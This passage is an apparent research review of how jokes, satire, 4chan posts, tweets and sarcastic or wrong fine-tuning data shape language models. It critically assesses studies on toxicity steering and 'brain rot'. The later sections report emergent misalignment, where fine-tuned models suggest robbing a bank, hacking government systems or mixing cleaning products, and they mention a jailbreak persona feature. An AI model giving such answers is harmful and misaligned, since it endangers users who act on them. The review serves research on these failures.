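All four small models gave better explanations with this prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 2.83 to 3.57 on Betoota articles and from 2.91 to 3.80 on Onion articles. A control prompt with the same four steps but no mention of narrators did even better in seven of eight comparisons, so the literary theory doesn't seem to be the reason for the improvement. Breaking the task into steps probably helped, and the judge may also have favored the longer answers that resulted.

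The models had more trouble naming the target. About half of the small models' answers got the lowest score, often because they treated the article's inventions as real. One Betoota article described Canada as a struggling "minnow nation" that had surprised everyone by winning a gold medal at the Winter Olympics. A model correctly named the skier who had won but took the joke that Canada was an underdog as fact. Its explanation of the satire still received a 4. Another article was about a woman who looks up from her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. The model gave this fictional character a career in recruitment and 38,000 Instagram followers.

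Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent such confusion by having one of the small models label each sentence of an article as real or exaggerated. However, scores for naming the target fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, with an average drop of 0.235 points across all 16. The researchers suggest that the "exaggerated" label discouraged models from using a sentence even when it referred to a real event. Satire usually distorts something true, so the most exaggerated sentence may also be the best clue to the target. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, since a small model assigned them.

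The two larger models did much better. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.08 for the target and 4.91 for the explanation, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.48 and 4.98. The narrator prompt barely improved these scores. Both models mostly answered without searching, so their knowledge of Australian politics and slang came largely from training or from the article itself. Their results aren't directly comparable with the weak Romanian ones, because this test used whole English articles with the names left in, and the models didn't have to identify them as satire.

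These scores are only as reliable as the judge. To check it, Gupta and two co-authors rated 50 of Llama's answers themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed fairly well about the target (0.78) but not about the quality of the explanation (0.36), so the scores for the target are more reliable. Their average ratings correlated at 0.68 with the judge's on both measures, and the judge was stricter. Nobody checked the larger models' answers in this way. The judge also had no reference answers, so it could have shared a model's mistake about a local event.

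The judge rated every small model's choices of narrator type as more accurate for The Onion than for Betoota, perhaps because the models knew American satire better. But the comparison is weak evidence about what satire the models had read, because Llama called most narrators in both newspapers naive and Mistral-7B called most of them madmen. The human annotators also barely agreed on the right type (0.22).

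### Writing jokes

Tests of joke writing can give some hints about the humor in the training data. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) uses jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes. The researchers picked out jokes that relied on stereotypes, removed the punchlines and kept 10,000 openings that were harmless by themselves. Six open models then wrote new punchlines.

One scoring program, trained on Reddit votes, estimated how well each joke would do on the forum. The researchers looked at the best-scoring punchline for each opening. The average score rose from 0.834 for jokes without stereotypes to 0.891 for strongly stereotyped ones, and from 0.844 for harmless jokes to 0.900 for severely toxic ones. A general-purpose language model, used as a second scorer, rated 80.9% of strongly stereotyped jokes "hilarious", against 68.7% of those without stereotypes. However,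 its humor ratings correlated only weakly with stereotypes and toxicity (about 0.10 and 0.21), so most of what made a joke score well was something else.

Dogra and colleagues speculate that models learned to be funny from forums where offensive jokes are popular. This is quite plausible for the first scorer, which learned directly from Reddit votes, but harder to establish for the models that wrote the jokes. When the researchers told OLMo-2 13B to complete the joke without being offensive, the share of stereotyped jokes fell only from 60.9% to 51.6%, and the share of toxic ones from 48.2% to 46.3%. This suggests that a one-line instruction doesn't easily override the model's habit of writing offensive jokes.

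Stereotyped punchlines were slightly more predictable than others to the three OLMo-2 models, as one would expect if such jokes were common in their training data, but slightly less predictable to the other three models. The openings also bias the results, because every one came from a joke that originally had a stereotyped ending, and a model might have seen some of those jokes in training. To trace the habit to Reddit, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without its jokes.

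The ratings of harm are uncertain as well. For the same group of jokes, one classifier found 71% toxic and the language model 35%.

A smaller test in the same study used existing satirical headlines, which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had produced by rewriting serious news headlines. The published percentages imply that human raters found 39 of GPT-4's 94 headlines funny, and 44 of GPT-3.5's 82. Stereotypes appeared in 20.5% of GPT-4's funny headlines and 9.1% of its others, but these percentages represent only eight and five headlines, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The toxicity scores are hard to trust because the rater also labelled about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic.

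### Reading a joke and having learned it

The detection and explanation tests above all show the model a joke and ask about it. They don't measure what the model learned from the same joke in training, where it may also have seen reposts without cues that the joke was satire. A model could identify an Onion article as satire and still repeat the article's claim when a user asks about the subject in plain words. Conversely, a model that fails to notice the satire in an isolated Romanian sentence may never have learned the claim in it.

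Some of the test articles were too recent to have been in the models' training data. Gupta and colleagues used four small models from 2024, which had never seen Betoota's story about the 2026 Winter Olympics. When a model accepted the story's premise that Canada was a minnow, it had misread the article it was given.

Baranov and colleagues gave ChatGPT the first sentence of about 12,000 jokes and asked it to continue. It reproduced the original ending word for word in 54 cases, but recalling a sentence is poor evidence that the model believes what the joke says. None of the studies above tested for belief by asking plainly worded questions without showing the model the joke.

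## Pretraining experiments with 4chan posts and popular tweets

Two studies compare models trained with and without forum posts or tweets. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling and bigotry, into the pretraining text of small models and found that offensive language became easier to suppress afterwards. Xing, Hong and colleagues (*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, 2025) took models that were already trained as assistants, trained them further on short, popular tweets, and found that they became worse at reasoning. Both sources presumably contain a lot of shitposting, but also much other material.

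### GPT-4chan

The best-known model trained on 4chan is older and had no proper comparison. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The dataset held more than 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, a case study of the episode. Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted over 30,000 messages on the board in a few days. Many AI researchers objected. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled access after more than 1,400 downloads, according to The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine.

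Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan was slightly more truthful than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The Gradient explains why this result means little. On the multiple-choice version, all three models did worse than random guessing, because the wrong answers are popular errors that models have often read. Anything that makes a model's choices more random therefore raises its score, and training GPT-J on random strings would probably have raised it even more. On the version where models write their own answers, a true but irrelevant reply counts as truthful.

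A newer imitation had the opposite result. For *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 7B, a much stronger base model, on over 2 million /pol/ threads. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. frzr-labs blames the board's conspiracy theories and satire, which would make this a rare case of jokes making a model less factually accurate. However, the model also lost 8.5 points on a mathematics test, so it may have become less capable in general. There was also no comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Both TruthfulQA results could have the same cause. If 4chan text makes a model's answers more random, its score will move toward chance, which is a rise for a model that started below chance and a fall for one that started above it.

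Hobbyists also report gains. *Assistant Pepe 70B* (2026), the page for a larger model tuned on 4chan data, reports that the model beat its Llama base model on a community benchmark. This evidence is also weak because nobody tuned a second copy of the base model on different text for comparison.

### Adding 4chan to clean pretraining text

Li and colleagues started from earlier findings that training a model to be polite bypasses its ability to write toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that if the ability remains, it might help for the model to represent toxicity more distinctly, because developers could then find and suppress it.

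The argument depends on how models store concepts. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are the directions of the two concepts, each with length 1. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Pushing a model away from a highly entangled concept also affects any other concept whose direction lies close to the same line.

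In a toy experiment, the researchers trained tiny networks to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Most patterns had an entanglement of around 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but became less so as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, a model that has read only filtered text might represent toxicity in a way that overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts.

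They then tested this by training language models with the Olmo-1B design, which has about a billion parameters. Every model got about 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this they added /pol/ posts in steps of 5%, from none up to 25%. They trained two models for each proportion, with different random seeds (the random choices made at the start of training). The amount of clean text stayed fixed so that a lack of it couldn't explain any harm.

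The 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general abilities. In one check, all models were trained on the same total number of tokens and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and university subjects. The score was 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so even the model trained without 4chan data had little ability that the posts could have reduced.

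To test whether training on 4chan posts made models represent toxicity more clearly, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that work from a model's internal activity, to distinguish toxic from harmless statements about minority groups. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. But the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

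To steer the models, the researchers shifted the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the models continued 3,000 openings from Toxigen, a set of harmless and hateful statements. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also shows the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
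|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. Weak steering made it less than half as toxic as the clean model and barely increased its loss.

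Strong steering did more damage, raising the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token typically fell by almost half, compared with about a quarter for the clean model. Because the same steering strength changes the 4chan model more, a fairer comparison uses settings that do similar damage. The 4chan model under medium steering (loss 2.85) scored 8.2 for toxicity, while the clean model under strong steering (loss 2.88) scored 19.8, so most of the 4chan model's advantage remains.

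The 4chan model's lead disappears with the same two settings on Real Toxicity Prompts, another set of openings that Li and colleagues used. The 4chan model scored 14.3 and the clean one 13.3. At milder settings the 4chan model was still slightly ahead, scoring 20.1 with a loss of 2.65 against the clean model's 20.4 with a loss of 2.72.

Preference training gives better support for the idea. In this method, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the one that raters preferred. After it, the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on Toxigen against 38.9 for the clean model, and 13.0 against 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, with nearly equal losses. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers also made the 4chan model much less toxic, but it ended up only slightly better than the clean one (37.6 against 39.3 on Toxigen). The best share of 4chan was 10% for steering and 10 to 15% for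 preference training, beyond which toxicity rose again. Li and colleagues warn that the best share probably depends on the model, and suggest that developers test whether removing bad text helps instead of assuming it. (They also compared their method with toxicity labels in the pretraining text, an approach that a later section covers.)

A test with adversarial prompts, which are designed to extract harmful answers, was less convincing. Without steering, the prompts succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could well be due to chance.

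### Training assistants on popular tweets

Xing and colleagues (revised 2026) started with four models already trained as assistants: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. They trained these models further on next-word prediction using tweets (continual pretraining), then briefly fine-tuned them on 5,000 instructions.

The experiment used two definitions of junk. Under the first, based on engagement, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, while control tweets had over 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Under the second, based on content, junk tweets contained material such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims or clickbait, while control tweets were accurate and thoughtful. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the tweets by content, and its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time. Each set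 of tweets contained 1.22 million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels, and the models trained on it three times.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge consists of hard school science questions, and here the model had to write out its reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts. The AdvBench figure measures how far the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

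| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control tweets, by engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| One-fifth junk, by engagement | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| All junk, by engagement | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Control tweets, by content | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| All junk, by content | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
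| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

In the study's main comparison, the model scored 72.1 on ARC-Challenge when all its training tweets were controls and 57.2 when all were junk, as defined by engagement. It scored 77.2 with no tweets, so the long, unpopular control tweets also did some harm.

The C4 result is a bigger problem for the "brain rot" idea. Training Llama on C4, which Li and colleagues used as their clean text, lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop from junk. Much of the damage to reasoning therefore seems to come from training a finished assistant further on almost any text. Junk has a clearer effect of its own on RULER, where the score fell by 23 points after training on junk and less than 4 after training on C4.

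The tweets' content mattered less than how much engagement they got. Junk tweets selected by content no longer reduced the ARC-Challenge score (77.6) when a fifth of the tweets were control tweets. Training on the thoughtful control tweets worsened the model's responses to harmful requests almost as much as training on the junk did.

Training on tweets selected by popularity alone lowered ARC-Challenge scores by 16.6 points compared with training on unpopular ones, while selecting by shortness alone lowered them by 10.0. The models never saw how many likes a tweet had, so the wording of popular and unpopular tweets must differ. Xing and colleagues found that the junk tweets selected by engagement were angrier and more negative than the control tweets, and referred more to the writer. Many short, popular tweets are probably also jokes, but the study includes no count of them.

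Llama's wrong answers suggest that it had partly picked up the form of a tweet. After training on engagement-based junk, it got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong and gave an answer with no reasoning in about three-quarters of those cases. After training on tweets chosen only for being short, it got 402 wrong and skipped the reasoning in 30% of them. When Llama didn't have to write out its reasoning, junk lowered its accuracy much less, from 46.2% after control training to 41.6% after junk training.

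The other models lost less than Llama. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B scored 88.1 without tweets, 88.0 after training on the engagement-based control tweets and 83.5 after training on the junk tweets. In the same order, Qwen3 4B scored 89.9, 90.3 and 86.4, and the smallest model scored 43.3, 38.1 and 31.4. Llama 3 70B also lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge after junk training, but Xing and colleagues report no control result for it, so further training of any kind might have caused the loss.

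### Personality scores

Xing and colleagues also gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes everyday situations and scores each choice for traits such as agreeableness or narcissism. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 in the untouched model to 75.7 after training on engagement-based junk. Training on the control tweets, which were long and had no likes, raised it to 39.7, about half that increase. Narcissism rose from 33.5 to 47.0 with junk but fell to 21.9 with control tweets. Agreeableness fell from 75.6 to 64.3 with junk and barely changed with control tweets (75.3).

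These scores didn't rise steadily with the share of junk. Llama's psychopathy score was 29.4 when half the tweets were junk, lower than with no junk. When junk was defined by content, the score was 46.1 with all junk but 9.3 with 80%. The other models showed nothing similar. Qwen2.5 7B never scored above 3 with any mixture, and Qwen3 4B scored 21.5 without training on tweets but 2.1 after training on all junk.

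Junk tweets are more hostile in tone, and a model that has just trained on them may pick more hostile options on a test, which would be weak evidence of a lasting change of character. Xing and colleagues treat tone only as a possible explanation.

### Attempts to repair the damage

Xing and colleagues tried to repair a Llama model trained only on engagement-based junk. They first asked the model to criticize and revise its own answers. It skipped its reasoning less often but made even more mistakes overall. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticisms instead, after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as often as it had before the junk training, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so some of the recovered accuracy came from a better model.

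More training undid only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction fine-tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk. Llama was still 17.3 points worse than the original model on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, 9 points worse on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. Further training on C4 or control tweets helped even less, which is unsurprising because both had harmed the original model.

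The researchers conclude that the damage to the model was deeply ingrained. That may be right, but they compared the repaired model with one that had never seen tweets. Applying the same repairs to a model trained on control tweets would have shown how much of the remaining gap came from the junk tweets. The repairs also used very little clean text, at most 2.4 million tokens, whereas modern models are trained on trillions.

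### Why the two results can both be true

Dilution partly explains why the two studies' results differ. Li and colleagues got their best results when 4chan made up about a tenth of the training text, while the tweet study found the largest losses when all of the training text was junk. When one-fifth of the tweets were junk, as defined by engagement, Llama did almost exactly as well as it did with control tweets, but the smallest Qwen model's RULER score fell from 67.8 to 62.4. Li and colleagues used far more bad text in total than the tweet study, about 2 billion tokens at the 10% level, but they always mixed it with clean text.

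The experiments also differ in the stage of training. A model trained on 4chan and ordinary web pages together can reduce its prediction loss by learning to tell them apart. An assistant trained only on tweets can't reduce its loss by keeping its old way of writing, because every example is a tweet. How far it drifts also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the model. When Xing and colleagues used a tenth of their usual rate, Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning was 46.3% after training on junk tweets and 50.4% after control tweets. At ten times the usual rate, the figures were 25.2% and 37.0%, so even the control tweets did serious damage at that rate.

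*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides more direct evidence that order matters. Six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters each finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, bad draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training.

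After fine-tuning, the model copy trained on safety text refused harmful requests no more often than the copy trained on ordinary web pages. Preference training then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy but only 24.0 points in the safety copy. This protection appeared only when the safety text came last in pretraining, and it almost disappeared when that final stretch was a very small part of the total. The experiment used no tweets or 4chan posts, but it shows that the same text can have different effects depending on when it appears in training.

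The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues' models scored 25 to 26% on ARC-Challenge with or without 4chan, which is no better than guessing, so they could hardly have shown a loss of reasoning like Llama's. Xing and colleagues did not test whether junk made a model easier to steer. The results agree where the measurements are most similar, since the 4chan models were more toxic before treatment and Llama became more willing to help with harmful requests.

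Later training may not always make bad pretraining text useful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI still influences a model's behavior after fine-tuning and preference training. Models pretrained on extra text portraying AI positively behaved better than models that relied on later training alone.

### Junk is different from a believable falsehood

Neither Li's nor Xing's team selected text for irony. /pol/ mixes sincere hatred with trolling, and Li's team treated all the 4chan text as toxic. In the tweet experiment, an exaggerated claim could count as junk whether its author was joking, lying or mistaken. Xing's team acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of particular kinds of content, such as misinformation.

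The two studies also didn't test whether the models learned to treat any of the jokes as true. A model's score on science questions can drop 20 points because it skips its reasoning, even if it learned nothing false from the tweets. It can also write like a /pol/ user without treating the board's claims as true.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give a reason to expect different results for believable falsehoods. They trained models from scratch on web text and added documents with their words shuffled. The shuffled documents made a model with 15 million parameters worse at predicting ordinary text, but eventually made one with 330 million parameters better at it, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as original text. They suggest that larger models can recognize the shuffled documents, keep them separate and still learn from them which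 words tend to occur together.

The advantage disappeared for the first word of a document, when the model has no evidence of whether the text is scrambled. A short joke without cues poses a similar problem, but even the rest of the text may not reveal that it is a joke.

Mohri and colleagues therefore expect the real harm to come from false statements in text that otherwise looks normal. Their example is a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it. They didn't test this, but they did check how common such text might be. For questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, they searched a web crawl for related documents and had a language model judge whether each one supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. But these subjects have plenty of serious writing,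 and jokes could easily outnumber serious writing in a data void.

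## Fine-tuning experiments with jokes, absurd questions and sarcastic advice

Fine-tuning data usually pairs requests with answers, and either can be a joke. Models fine-tuned on absurd questions with serious answers have scored surprisingly well on tests. Fine-tuning on crude, sarcastic or wrong answers can change how a model behaves on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

### Absurd questions from Ruozhiba

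Ruozhiba, whose name means "moron forum", is part of Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese discussion site. Its users post puns, riddles and questions with a hidden flaw. In *RuozhiBench*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) translate one question as "If you stretch your leg to trip a moving car, will it overturn?" Another is why a laptop's fan is still so loud after its owner pressed the mute button.

In *COIG-CQIA*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected 45,173 Chinese requests and answers from 18 sources, including 240 from Ruozhiba. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, on one source at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to about 200 test requests, which ranged from summarizing text to solving math problems. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

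| Text used for fine-tuning | Qwen2-7B, average | Qwen2-7B, mathematics | Qwen2-7B, rewriting | LLaMA-2-13B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba | 83.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 42.7 |
| Questions about Chinese values | 72.8 | 78.6 | 85.0 | 39.9 |
| Logic exams | 60.2 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 29.9 |
| Douban (book and film reviews) | 47.0 | 81.0 | 34.0 | 22.2 |
| WikiHow guides | 30.2 | 62.4 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
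| All sources | 68.7 | 66.7 | 59.0 | 41.9 |
| Balanced selection of sources | 70.3 | 83.3 | 58.5 | 43.5 |

With Qwen, the 240 Ruozhiba items beat every other source on all ten types of task, and beat the full collection by almost 15 points. With LLaMA, they were the best single source, but the balanced selection of about 12,700 items did slightly better.

### Whether the jokes taught reasoning

Liang and colleagues believe that the forum's logical traps and wordplay strengthened the models' reasoning and their grasp of Chinese. They did not test this, and their other results give reasons to doubt it. If practice in logic were responsible, training on the 422 questions from logic exams should have helped about as much, but Qwen averaged only 60.2 after it. Training on Ruozhiba nearly doubled Qwen's mathematics score, a gain of 44 points, but training on book and film reviews also raised that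 score to 81.0. Ruozhiba also raised Qwen's rewriting score by 38 points, although rewriting needs little logic.

The answers are a more likely cause than the jokes. Liang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they took their questions from the titles of the forum's 500 most upvoted threads, leaving out unsuitable ones. People identified the trap in each question and prompted GPT-4 repeatedly until it answered correctly. GPT-4 therefore wrote the answers, although a table in the paper lists the dataset as human-generated. Qwen learned to respond to questions like the one about the car with a careful explanation of what is wrong with them. Several other sources used answers that people had written for other purposes, such as film reviews, and these are poor examples of how an assistant should reply.

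The judge, GPT-4o, may have added to the advantage, because it is GPT-4's successor and may prefer answers in a similar style. Liang and colleagues also had people compare models' answers, but that comparison used a model trained on the balanced selection, so there is no human check on the score of 83.5.

The training was also very brief. The stated recipe uses batches of 128 items and goes through the data five times. If Liang and colleagues used it for every source, the model was updated only about nine times on the 240 Ruozhiba items, compared with about 1,760 times on the full collection. Nine updates can hardly teach a model to reason, but they may be enough to teach a base model to answer a request properly and then stop.

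Longer training can also make a model worse. Qwen's score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 83.2 to 76.9 after training on the full collection. Ruozhiba's lead over the full collection may therefore be partly because it changed the model less. But brief training can't fully explain the lead, since training on the logic exams would have involved only about 16 updates and gave much worse results.

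A better experiment would have GPT-4 answer 240 ordinary questions by the same procedure and train a second model on those answers. If that model did as well, the absurdity of the questions would be irrelevant. The closest comparison in the study is Alpaca-zh, another dataset with model-written answers. After training on it, Qwen scored 88.0 at rewriting, close to the Ruozhiba result, but only 15.2 at mathematics. That run used far more items, so it doesn't show whether the absurdity mattered.

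The experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit from pretraining on raw forum posts, which have no correct answers added. It also couldn't have shown a model learning a joke as fact, because the added answers corrected the false premises.

### Ruozhiba as a test

Researchers could test the reasoning explanation more directly by checking whether a model trained on some Ruozhiba questions gets better at spotting the trick in others. Zhai and colleagues built a suitable test but used it only on existing models. They reduced 86,000 posts to 677 questions that still worked in English and gave them to 17 models. Three other models, given an explanation of each trick, graded the answers from 0 to 4.

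The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 62 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 54, while people score above 90. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The grading was also unreliable. Two of the judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, differed by at least two points on half the items, even after the researchers averaged repeated ratings.

Because of such disagreements, Zhai and colleagues made a second version in which a model only has to choose the better of two answers. Llama 3.1 70B did best, choosing correctly about 78% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku fell from first place to ninth, with about 70%. Newer models may also have seen the questions before, since the forum's posts appear in other datasets, such as Chumor, a collection of Chinese humor mentioned in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025).

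### Joking answers and bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on jokes can make it less funny. *HumorGen* (2026) fine-tuned a joke-writing model on 998 jokes by Shaun Eli, a professional comedian. The model's humor rating, calculated by comparing models' jokes in pairs, fell from 1083.9 to 653.1, and it wrote weak puns in the form "Why did...? Because...". The paper attributes this to the difference between stand-up comedy, which depends on performance, and jokes that have to work on the page.

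A more serious worry is that training on joking answers might change a model's general character. The best-known evidence comes from training on harmful answers rather than funny ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This spread from a narrow kind of bad output to bad behavior in general is called emergent misalignment.

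*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. For each subject, the researchers made one set of subtly wrong answers and one of obviously wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers are closer to satire because they were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

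The subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong advice. Models may be less influenced by absurd advice, but the difference could also come from the scoring. The grader classed satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new ones. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such answers, so some of their bad advice may have gone uncounted because it sounded like a joke.

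In mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, while the threshold for code was 75%. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%.

### Features for sarcasm and satire

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of simpler components called features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, and steered the original model along each of them. Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the others involve sarcasm:

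- "Sarcastic advice" is most active on long passages that recommend reckless or unethical schemes as a joke.
- "Sarcasm/satire" is most active on sarcastic remarks in reported speech.
- "Sarcasm in fiction" is most active on sarcastic lines from fictional characters.
- "What not to do" is most active on sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering it towards the "sarcasm/satire" feature made it state more falsehoods. The "sarcasm in fiction" feature had the greatest effect on how often it gave satirical or absurd answers, and was much more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice.

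Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including some who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on terrible advice then makes the model more likely to imitate those characters, including their other habits. In terms of the mixture formula, the training raises the weight on one kind of text for every question, even those the new examples don't cover.

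If this is right, satire in the pretraining data may supply one of the characters that bad fine-tuning later brings out. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a model trained without satire. The researchers also named the features by looking at the texts that activated them most, so a name like "sarcastic advice" may be only a rough description.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that sarcasm features also became more active in four open models after training on bad advice. This support is weaker than it seems, because the researchers hand-picked the features they examined and, following earlier work, gave priority to sarcastic ones. The feature with the most control over misalignment was also not a sarcastic one in any of the four models. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, it was a "harmful jailbreak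 persona", linked to attempts to make an assistant drop its restrictions.

The researchers then searched a million web pages from the collection used for Olmo 3 for ones that activated these features. The pages that activated the sarcasm features covered very different topics but shared an ironic, mocking or cynical tone, so they would be hard to filter out by subject.

Fine-tuning on human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues selected pages that activated Gemma 3's jailbreak feature, added a matching request to each and trained the model on the pairs. The highest misalignment rate in any run was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When they trained the model on new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration, the misalignment rate rose to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired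 by random pages gave a misalignment rate of 4.0%, so the content of the pages mattered too.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with human-written wrong answers and insecure code, which caused less than 1% misalignment in models that stayed coherent. The danger may therefore depend on bad advice being written as an assistant's reply, or on some property of model-written text, and ordinary satirical articles have neither.

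*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also supports the idea that training brings out an existing character. In one 14-billion-parameter model, it identified a small set of internal directions that existed before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. However, blocking the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the method did not separate giving bad advice from taking on a bad character.

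The character may also be inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. A model can apparently learn to behave like a character without describing itself as that character, so asking a model about its character is an unreliable test.

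### Crude but harmless answers

Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people, but most shitposts are only rude or silly. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes an afternoon's experiment in which J Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 answers that were correct but about excrement. For example, the answer to a question about what one might find on a pavement is "Dog poo". A separate model checked the answers and found none of them harmful.

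The fine-tuned model occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as expressing a wish to hack into government systems or encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products. A control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions, did so less often. But the crude answers were much harder for the original model to predict (a starting loss of about 6, against 3 for the ordinary ones), so training on them probably changed the model more.

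A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, gives some reason to think that misalignment doesn't depend only on the amount of change. It used the same answers reworded in mystical language, so that manure on a field became consciousness fertilizing itself. The initial loss was even higher, about 7, but the model did not become as misaligned. One possible explanation is that people who give crude answers in the pretraining text also tend to misbehave in other ways, while mystics don't. Nobody has tested this, and both experiments used a small model and few examples.

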